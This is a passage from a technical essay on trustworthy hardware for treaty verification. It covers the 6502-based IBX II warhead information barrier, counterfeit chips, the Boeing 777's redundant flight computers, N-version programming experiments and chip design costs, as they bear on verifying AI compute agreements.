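1. Gamma rays hit a sodium-iodide crystal, which gives off a flash of light for each one. A sensor turns the flash into a voltage pulse, and the pulse is higher for gamma rays with more energy. One of the extra cards supplies the sensor with high voltage.
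2. The other card measures the height of the pulse and converts it into a number from 0 to 255. Including the transfer to memory, this takes about 50 microseconds.
3. The 6502 keeps a tally for each number and stops after 262,144 pulses.
4. It finds a known peak, which comes from thorium welding rods wrapped around the crystal, and rescales the readings to put that peak in the right place.
5. It merges the 256 tallies into twelve broad energy bins and compares them with the template.

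The comparison is a chi-squared test. If M is the count in a bin and T is the template's count for the same bin, then

χ² = sum over the twelve bins of (M − T)² / T

If the template has 20,000 counts in one bin, chance typically changes the measured count by about 141, the square root of 20,000, which adds about 1 to the total. A substitution that adds 600 counts, or 3%, adds 18 to the total from that bin alone. The device passes the object if the total stays below an agreed threshold.

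At a typical 2,000 pulses a second, the count takes 131 seconds, so the result is ready in two to three minutes. The program is about 4,000 bytes long. Kryukov and colleagues wanted a processor that could do at least 100 million calculations a second, because their instrument had to locate individual peaks in detailed spectra. Comparing twelve totals with twelve others is much simpler, which saves far more computing than any clever programming of the 6502.

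### How often it was wrong

Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source to represent a genuine warhead and added a weak caesium-137 source to represent a fake. They measured each version 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. An arbitrarily chosen threshold of 100 separated them without error.

The experimenters did not state an error rate. Even a device that makes no mistakes in 150 trials could have a true error rate as high as about 2%. They made the template by averaging 150 measurements of the same cobalt source, and apparently then tested those measurements as genuine. The experiment therefore shows that the device can detect a small difference, but it reveals little about drift over several months or variation between two real warheads of the same type.

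Glaser and colleagues later reported 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. All stayed well below a threshold of 30, which they calculated a genuine object would exceed about once in 1,000 tests. An inspector could deal with such a false alarm by repeating the measurement. Every measurement used the real ball, so the test did not measure how often a fake would pass. Neither experiment included anyone trying to fool the instrument.

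### Trust in an old design

The device pairs in the earlier sections all depend on a second design to catch a backdoor in the first. Kütt and Glaser instead want both sides to rely on the same old chip, chosen because it is unlikely to contain a backdoor. In the formula from the first section, diversity reduces the shared fraction β, while using one old chip leaves β at one and is meant to bring p, the chance of a weakness, close to zero.

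They give two reasons to expect a low p. An engineer in the 1970s could not have planted a weakness to defeat an instrument that nobody would specify for another forty years, and a chip with a few thousand transistors has very little room to hide one. Kütt told Princeton Engineering that scientists could check every transistor, which is impossible for the billions in a modern processor.

The argument covers accidental flaws less fully, but the chip's long use helps reveal them. Programmers have known for decades that one of the 6502's jump instructions fetches the wrong address in certain cases, and they avoid those cases. A newer chip with equally few transistors would not have had as many people looking for its flaws.

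However, some parts of IBX II are newer. The card that measures the pulses uses a commercial converter chip, the AD1674, and a sealed module supplies the high voltage. Every pulse goes through the converter before it reaches the 6502, so a tampered converter could feed the processor the readings of a genuine warhead. Kütt and Glaser say that ordinary discrete parts could replace the module, but they offer no such substitute for the converter. The program is also new, but both sides can read all 4,000 of its bytes.

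The template also needs protection, because the host keeps it between inspections and could alter it. Glaser and colleagues store it on a 512-bit punched card. The instrument reads the card and displays its hash. If the hash is the same at every inspection, the host has not changed the card. The template takes up 288 of the bits, and another 208 are padding that the host chooses, which prevents an inspector from guessing the template by trying likely values against the hash.

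### A modern chip in an old package

A chip's age is a guarantee only if the chip is really old, and sellers already fake old processors for small profits. LinuxJedi, a hobbyist, bought a chip marked as a Rockwell 65C02, a later low-power version of the 6502. Some of the printing came off with acetone, and an electronic tester identified the chip as an ordinary 6502. *Inside a counterfeit 8086 processor* (2020) describes a buyer who opened what looked like a 1978 Intel chip and found under the microscope that it was fake. Hackaday's *When Is A 6502 Not Quite A 6502?* (2023) reports that some counterfeiters have chips specially made to imitate better-known ones.

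A government could do this far better. The 6502's silicon measures 3.9 by 4.3 millimetres. Made with the process SMIC uses for Huawei's latest accelerators, a chip that size could hold about 1.9 billion transistors, enough for roughly 450,000 copies of the 6502. It could imitate the original in every test and still have plenty of room for a hidden program.

The host may also have time to make the swap. Under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, inspectors sent their equipment to the host country 30 days ahead, and the host stored it between uses. Vavrek and colleagues propose running the instrument through the same random sequence of settings before and after the host has held it. That would catch clumsy tampering, but a good imitation would produce the right outputs until something triggered it.

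Opening the package would expose a modern substitute immediately. The 6502's features are about 8 microns wide, the size of a red blood cell, so an ordinary microscope can show them. As with secure elements, inspectors could open only a sample. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector supplies n copies of an instrument, the host destroys all but two to examine them, and the parties use the last two interchangeably. They put the chance that a malicious substitution goes unnoticed at

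2 / (n × (n − 1))

With ten copies, the formula gives a 2.2% chance that two altered copies are the two that survive. This figure matters only if a cheat needs both. A single altered copy survives with probability 2/n, or 20%, and one may be enough to leak a secret. Reducing that chance to 2% would take 100 copies. Princeton Engineering puts the cost of the design at roughly $250, so 100 copies would cost about $25,000.

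Checking a chip under a microscope also requires a reference circuit to compare it with. *Archaeology* reports that the 6502's creator no longer knows where the original hand-drawn schematic is. In *Visualizing a classic CPU in action*, James, Silverman and Silverman reconstructed the circuit by modelling each physical layer of the chip. Their reconstruction has 3,510 transistors, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, while Kütt and Glaser cite 4,237, or 3,218 without the 1,019 that serve only as resistors. The difference probably comes from different ways of counting, but the two sides would have to agree on one reference circuit before comparing a chip with it.

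Photographs would also miss changes to the chemical doping. A state with an old production line could make new 6502s that look right but behave wrongly, although it would have very few transistors to work with. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age or origin of the parts directly, which would defend against this better than examining the circuit.

### Old stock, one maker or ordinary parts

Western Design Center, the American company that now makes the 6502 family, estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. A warhead treaty might need a few thousand chips, including those that inspectors destroy, so old stock should be enough.

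New chips are made from a design file that people who knew about computerised inspections could have altered. Microprocessor Report's *The 6502 Is Alive and Sighted in Arizona* (1998) describes how Western Design Center converted the hand-made layout of its 65C02 into a file that any foundry could use. The company's *W65C02S Datasheet* lists processes of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 microns and a speed of 14 MHz. The chip is still simple, but a Chinese inspector would also have to trust a single company in Arizona. If the old stock ran out, the argument from age would no longer apply, leaving only the argument from simplicity.

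Kowitt and colleagues rely on simplicity alone. Their barrier has no processor or software, only about 500 components, mostly resistors, capacitors and single transistors that any electronics shop sells. They fire neutrons through the object and count only those that arrive within agreed time windows. The ratio of counts in two windows was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference too large to be chance. The raw signal, which might contain secrets, passes through 15 of the components.

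They argue that old computers reduce the problem of trust but don't solve it, because both sides still have to check a program. They also acknowledge that someone could swap a component in their own circuit during manufacture or shipping, and they leave the rules for checking parts to future work. Many companies make interchangeable versions of these components, so each side could buy its own, which is a great advantage for a buyer worried about suppliers.

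### Why a 6502 can't watch a data centre

In a data centre, a barrier this simple would have to handle far more data. A single cable at the edge of the building may carry 100 gigabits, or 12.5 billion bytes, a second. The 6502 needs at least two clock cycles for each instruction, so at 1 MHz it executes at most 500,000 instructions a second. At that rate, the cable carries 25,000 bytes during each instruction. It would carry all the readings in a warhead measurement, 262,144 bytes, in 21 microseconds.

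More processors do not help much. A 6502 takes four cycles to load one byte from an input, so reading the traffic would take 50,000 processors. Hashing it would take 12.5 million, assuming roughly 1,000 cycles a byte for an eight-bit processor. Western Design Center's 14 MHz version would cut that to about 900,000, but the argument from age would no longer apply. The programmable chip in Cankaya and colleagues' gateway could hash the traffic of four such cables.

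Dividing the traffic among all those processors would also take a modern chip, because the chip would have to run at the full speed of the cable. Like a tampered transceiver, it could pass harmless data to the old processors. Recording only random samples has the same drawback, because capturing even a short burst at that speed takes fast electronics.

Warheads don't present this difficulty, because the detector produces only a few thousand pulses a second. Sandia's *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* makes the similar point that, in arms control, all but the simplest measurements need a complex processor.

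### Jobs small enough

Several steps in AI verification involve little data, mostly because larger machines have already reduced it. The table estimates how long one 1 MHz 6502 would need for some of them, again assuming 1,000 cycles per byte hashed.

| Task | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compare three computers' 64-byte results | 192 bytes | A few milliseconds |
| Combine both sides' random numbers to pick 3,200 challenges | 32 kilobytes | About half a minute |
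| Hash a day of power readings, one a second | 173 kilobytes | About 3 minutes |
| Check the day's 3,200 challenged records against their hashes | 120 megabytes | 33 hours |
| Hash one second of traffic on a 100-gigabit cable | 12.5 gigabytes | 145 days |

The fourth task is surprisingly feasible. If each hash covers 150 packets of 250 bytes, two old processors could keep up, though re-running the AI model on that data would still take modern accelerators.

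The 6502 is also suited to power readings, but a meter needs a converter, like the one in IBX II, that both sides would have to check. Adding up signed receipts for computation is harder, because a 6502 would probably need several minutes to check one modern signature. At five minutes each, 10,000 receipts would take about five weeks.

The best use for a 6502 may be the first one in the table, comparing the results of the three computers in Cankaya's sealed cluster. Whoever controls that comparison controls the verdict. The chip could do it using only hashes, without handling the Prover's data. The job may not need a processor, since a few dozen separate transistors can compare two streams of bits and light a lamp at the first difference. Each side could build its own copy from parts sold in its own country.

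## Boeing's three processors and the price of a second design

Airliners already carry different computers that check one another's results. The Boeing 777, in service since 1995, was Boeing's first airliner with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers turn the pilot's movements into electrical commands for the wing and tail. Its designers worried about generic errors, which are mistakes present in every copy of a part. They also had to keep the aircraft flying on the correct result when computers disagreed, whereas the security processor in a treaty device can simply lock.

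### Nine lanes in three boxes

Boeing tripled every hardware resource that the 777's flight controls depend on: computers, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths (Yeh, 1998, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*). The three primary flight computers, or channels, share the same design, and each contains three "lanes". According to FlightGlobal, each lane has its own kind of microprocessor and its own power supply.

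| Processor | Instruction set | Designer and manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 80486 | x86 | Intel |
| Motorola 68040 | 68000 | Motorola |
| AMD 29050 | 29000 | AMD |

Engineers who worked on the 777's computers describe three different processors. Bartley (2001), a Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes identical in the handbook chapter *Boeing B-777*, but he probably means that they all do the same calculations.

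A command from the pilot goes through four steps:

1. Analogue units measure how far the pilot has moved the controls and send the number to all three channels.
2. All nine lanes calculate where the wing and tail surfaces should go.
3. The three lanes in each channel compare their answers. If one is wrong, the other two shut it out.
4. Each channel compares its answer with those of the other two channels and sends out the middle one.

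Taking the middle value lets the system ignore a wrong answer without identifying it. Bartley describes a faulty altimeter that reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200. If the other two altimeters read 198 and 203, the computer uses 203, whereas an average would have given 300.

A Verifier could apply the same rule to three processors' counts of an accelerator's operations. If the two unsabotaged processors report 9.98 and 10.02 units and the sabotaged one reports 4, the middle value is 9.98. The saboteur can only move the result between the other two counts, and small rounding differences no longer stop the device. Like majority voting, though, the rule needs a third supplier outside the two blocs.

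Boeing also kept controls that do not depend on the nine lanes. In what Bartley calls direct mode, the analogue units work without the flight computers. Steel cables still operate two of the wing spoiler panels and a backup control for the tail. These controls would still work if all the lanes shared a mistake, much as whistleblowers could still report violations if all the electronic layers of verification shared a flaw.

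### One program, three compilers

Boeing at first wanted the software to be as varied as the processors. GEC-Marconi Avionics, the British company that built the computers, set up three teams to write the same program in three languages. These were C, Ada and PL/M, according to *Boeing 777* (Pilgrim, 2002), a newsgroup post by one of the company's engineers. The company then dropped two of the versions. According to Palin, another GEC-Marconi engineer, the finished aircraft runs one Ada program, which three different compilers translate for the three processors.

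Accounts differ on why Boeing made this decision. Gillon (2002), who worked on the project until the 777 entered service, wrote in *Re: naval systems* that Boeing decided very late because of certain decisions by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Ward (1996), in *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, recalled, but did not believe, a magazine article saying that the C and PL/M teams stopped after 18 months and became testers because the experts needed to work together. In another version, the teams had to ask Boeing so many questions about the requirements that the answers destroyed their independence. Gillon was closest to the work, but a newsgroup post written seven years later is weak evidence of what the FAA decided.

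The result protects against some generic errors but not others. The other two lanes would outvote a processor that divided two numbers wrongly, as Intel's Pentium did in some cases in 1994, or a lane whose compiler had mistranslated the program. A mistake in the Ada program would be in all nine lanes, so they would agree on the wrong answer.

### What Boeing could buy

Buyers of personal computers, workstations and printers had already paid to develop the three processors, so Boeing did not have to. In the early 1990s an engineer could order chips of similar capability from three companies, each of which had designed its own core for its own instruction set and made the chip in its own factories.

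A designer who went back to the same three companies now would find much less variety. AMD stopped developing the 29000 family in 1995 and now sells mostly x86 processors, as Intel does. Motorola's chip business became part of NXP, which relies heavily on Arm cores. TSMC makes AMD's main processors and some of Intel's and NXP's. Two of the three chips would therefore share an instruction set, and all three could easily come from the same foundry.

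A buyer can still find several unrelated designs for small controllers, but has less choice among faster chips and almost none among accelerators. Huawei's Ascend 950 is the obvious partner for an Nvidia chip. However, it is much slower, whereas Boeing's three lanes could all finish the same calculation in the same fraction of a second.

All three of Boeing's suppliers were also American. This did not matter, because Boeing was guarding against mistakes and had no reason to suspect a chipmaker of sabotage.

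### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers had long assumed that separate teams make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write versions of the same program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads points from a radar, checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

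Each of the 27 students worked alone from the same written requirements, and Knight and Leveson answered questions only by email. A program had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared each program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of the tests. But they often failed together.

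| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

In total, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number would have been about 127. Knight and Leveson calculated that the difference was 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

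Some of these failures came from subtle mistakes. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but the program compared numbers to a limited precision. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ by a factor of two, yet both cosines round to 1.0000. Other students checked whether three points lie on a line by looking at the angle between them, but tested for only 0 degrees or only 180 degrees, when either means the points are on a line. The written requirements caused neither mistake. Two engineers in rival blocs who each design a circuit to count an accelerator's operations could also make the same mistake, such as counting a combined multiply-and-add instruction as one operation when it performs two.

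Knight and Leveson's counts also give a rare measured value for the shared fraction β. The average program failed on 702 tests and the average pair failed together on 13, so on average a program shared about 1.8% of its failures with any given partner. The pairs varied widely, and many never failed together. But one of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and a program from Irvine, on the other side of the country, failed on all of them. A buyer who picks two designs cannot tell beforehand whether they will share few failures or many.

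### The quarrel over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had proposed building systems from several independently written programs, rejected the result, as did some of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and that the problem was too small to allow different solutions. They had given their own programmers a 64-page specification, compared with Knight and Leveson's six pages, and had found only two pairs of identical faults among 93.

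Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their students' programs had failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They said the longer specification was longer because it prescribed the algorithms, which leaves less room for variety. They also objected to counting identical faults, because two programs can contain different mistakes and still fail on the same difficult input. UCLA had not tested whether failures coincided.

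The critics were right that students had written short programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson had said themselves that the result might not extend to other problems. However, a later experiment supports their finding. David Eckhardt of NASA led a group that included John Kelly, one of the UCLA critics, and tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports that these programs did not fail independently either.

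Neither experiment showed that separate programs are useless. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on 0.07% of tests, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004%, almost twenty times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been more than thirty times lower still.

The critics argued that a system gives a wrong result only if its programs fail in a similar way, not merely at the same time. Knight and Leveson rejected this because an aircraft that gets no answer is also in danger. The argument matters more for verification, because a treaty device should withhold its certificate when its processors disagree. Two different wrong answers then cause only a false alarm. If each processor reports only yes or no, however, two wrong answers are always the same. Designers should therefore compare the processors' detailed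 figures before reducing them to a pass or a fail.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) built a formal model of why the programs failed together and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent shared failures. Some inputs are harder than others, and people make mistakes on the same ones.

### Why a third design adds so little

With p, the chance that one device fails, at 0.01 and β at 0.1, two devices fail together with a probability of 0.00108. If a third device is open to the same shared causes, the formula becomes

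P(all three fail) = βp + ((1−β)p)³

The second term shrinks to less than a millionth, but the first does not change, so the total is still 0.00100. It would still be 0.00100 with a hundred designs, because shared causes set a floor of βp that only a lower β can reduce.

| β | Two designs | Three designs | Reduction from the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 0.00100 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.00059 | 0.00050 | 15% |
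| 0.02 | 0.00030 | 0.00020 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 0.00010 | 49% |

A third design becomes worth buying when β is about as small as p, because the separate failures then contribute as much as the shared ones.

The formula understates the benefit of a third design because it assumes that a shared cause disables every device. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, common mistakes usually affected only some of the programs. Any two programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million, but any three on only about one. Reliability engineers allow for this with a second fraction, often written γ, which is the chance that a cause that has disabled two devices also disables the third. With β at 0.1 and γ at one half, three designs would fail together with a probability of about 0.0005, half the floor in the table.

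A Verifier who buys a third design should therefore choose one that lacks what the first two have in common. If TSMC made both, the third should come from another foundry, even if it is a worse chip, since for a saboteur inside the foundry, γ is close to one for every chip made there.

Lowering β also takes more than hiring a second team. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common ways of failing and deliberately change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs differ. For an operation counter, this could mean one team counting the instructions the accelerator receives and the other estimating the work from the data moving in and out of memory. If the first team forgot a type of instruction, its count would be wrong, but the error probably wouldn't affect the second team's estimate.

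Testing cannot confirm that the effort has worked when the target is very strict. The FAA in effect allows critical aircraft systems one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run a system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that neither experiments nor the other arguments for it can justify the assumption of independent failures at this level. A treaty's designers will therefore have to set β by judgement.

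### What a chip costs to design

Designing a chip is a one-off cost that stays the same however many chips are made. A design cost of D, spread over N devices, adds D/N to the cost of each. A $50 million design over 100,000 devices adds $500, or about 1.7% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. A $500 million design over the same number adds $5,000, or about 17%.

The most commonly quoted figures come from International Business Strategies, an American consultancy, and date from about 2018. The last three columns below show the same division for these figures.

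| Manufacturing process | Estimated design cost | Per device, if 100,000 | Share of a $30,000 accelerator | Per device, if 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $38 million | $380 | 1.3% | $10 |
| 28 nm | $51 million | $510 | 1.7% | $13 |
| 16 nm | $106 million | $1,060 | 3.5% | $27 |
| 7 nm | $298 million | $2,980 | 9.9% | $75 |
| 5 nm | $542 million | $5,420 | 18% | $136 |

These estimates are old, and outsiders cannot check how the consultancy reached them. They cover a large, complicated chip and its software, so a small security processor that reuses tested blocks should cost much less. But a treaty device would need mathematical proofs, outside review and protection against tampering that ordinary products do without, which would add to its cost. The estimates are best for comparing one process with another, and the more than tenfold rise from 40 to 5 nanometres is more believable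 than any single figure.

Actual costs can be far below or far above those in the table. Before it closed in 2025, the American company Efabless charged about $10,000 for roughly a hundred copies of a small chip made on an old 130-nanometre process. It kept the price down by putting many customers' designs on one wafer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that developing the Blackwell generation had cost about $10 billion. Nvidia can spread that over millions of chips, but if a treaty body spent as much developing a rival accelerator and needed only 100,000, the design alone would add $100,000 to the cost of each.

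The number of devices matters as much as the manufacturing process. If the treaty covers four million accelerators and each carries a security processor from each bloc, even a 5-nanometre design adds less than half a percent. Aarne and Petrie's illustrative 5% for a second processor would then have to consist almost entirely of other costs, such as making, packaging and checking it. Far fewer gateways are needed. Cankaya's site of 200,000 accelerators needs 150 programmable logic chips (FPGAs) at $5,000 each, so ten such sites would need 1,500. At that volume, a custom chip that cost $50 million to design would add over $33,000 to each device, so the FPGA is much cheaper.

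### Costs that the design price leaves out

A second design needs its own reviewers, because a team that checks both chips may miss the same flaw twice, as Infineon's evaluators did. Twenty specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost $60 million over a ten-year treaty, more than the $50 million design itself.

A verification device needs spare parts for as long as the treaty lasts, and one with chips from two suppliers can no longer be repaired once either supplier drops its product. AMD dropped the 29000 family in the year the 777 entered service. By 2003 Boeing was fitting newly built 777s with new primary flight computers, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003). Airlines have time to find a replacement because a 777 can fly with some of its lanes broken. FlightGlobal reports that it can fly indefinitely with one of its nine lanes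 broken. Bartley reports that it can fly for ten days with two broken lanes in different channels, or for one day without a whole channel. A treaty could copy these rules and let a data centre run for a fixed number of days with only one of the device's processors working, with inspectors on site.

Two teams also have to finish every update on time. Suppose devices stop unless they get new firmware every three months, and each team has a 95% chance of meeting each deadline. The chance of at least one missed deadline in a year would be 19% with one team and 34% with two.

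False alarms could be the largest drawback of a second design. In Knight and Leveson's data, for each test on which an average pair of programs both failed, there were about 106 on which only one did. Comparing the programs' outputs would have raised an alarm on all 106, each caused by an unintentional error. If each device paired processors from rival blocs, and such errors made a pair disagree once in ten years, 100,000 devices would produce about 27 false alarms a day.

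The consequences of an alarm depend on whether the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and turned red when the results differed, and an Airbus A310 flap control that disconnected itself because the crew could land without it. A red signal delays a few trains. Cankaya estimates that stopping one group of 256 accelerators costs up to $100,000 a day, so 27 alarms that each stopped a group for a day would cost up to $2.7 million.

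A device that waits for two answers also runs only as fast as the slower chip. If the answers have to match exactly, neither chip can use fast arithmetic that the other lacks. Boeing's engineers accepted a similar restriction when they used only a subset of Ada that worked on all three processors.

Software is the only part of a second design that is clearly getting cheaper. Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper and that people are experimenting with many versions again. These versions may not be independent, however. If both blocs' engineers write their firmware with the same model, or with two models trained on the same textbooks, the model or its training data becomes a shared cause of errors, of the kind Knight and Leveson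 found in their students.

### The four kinds of hardware, from cheapest to dearest

The ranking below is a rough judgement from these figures and from the suppliers available in each bloc.

| Hardware | Where a second independent line would come from | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and taps | Parts on sale in both countries, with hashing circuits on FPGAs | A few million dollars of engineering |
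| Secure elements | Existing Western and Chinese chips | Millions for testing and integration, or about $40 million for a new 40 nm design |
| Security processors | A new chip in each bloc | Perhaps $50–300 million, plus review |
| Accelerators | Huawei, or a new company | Billions |

Sensors and taps come first because they don't require anyone to design a chip. Adding a second supplier's tap takes some engineering time and, at the edge of a very large site, less than $1 million in parts. Secure elements are nearly as cheap because Chinese and Western companies already sell unrelated ones, though the Verifier has to open some to confirm that they are unrelated.

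A treaty's money would make the most difference in security processors. No pair of existing products is suitable, so without public funding no one will develop the second design. Its price depends heavily on how fast the processor has to be. If an older manufacturing process is enough, the design could cost less than ten years of reviewing it.

Developing a second line of accelerators would cost far more than any verification budget, but China is already paying for one for its own reasons. A Verifier only has to buy the chips, and enough Huawei Ascends to check a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia accelerators would cost about $10 million. Boeing also got its variety from chips that other customers had paid to develop. But the buyer has no say in the design, and neither Nvidia nor Huawei has any commercial reason to make its chips' results easy to compare with the other's.
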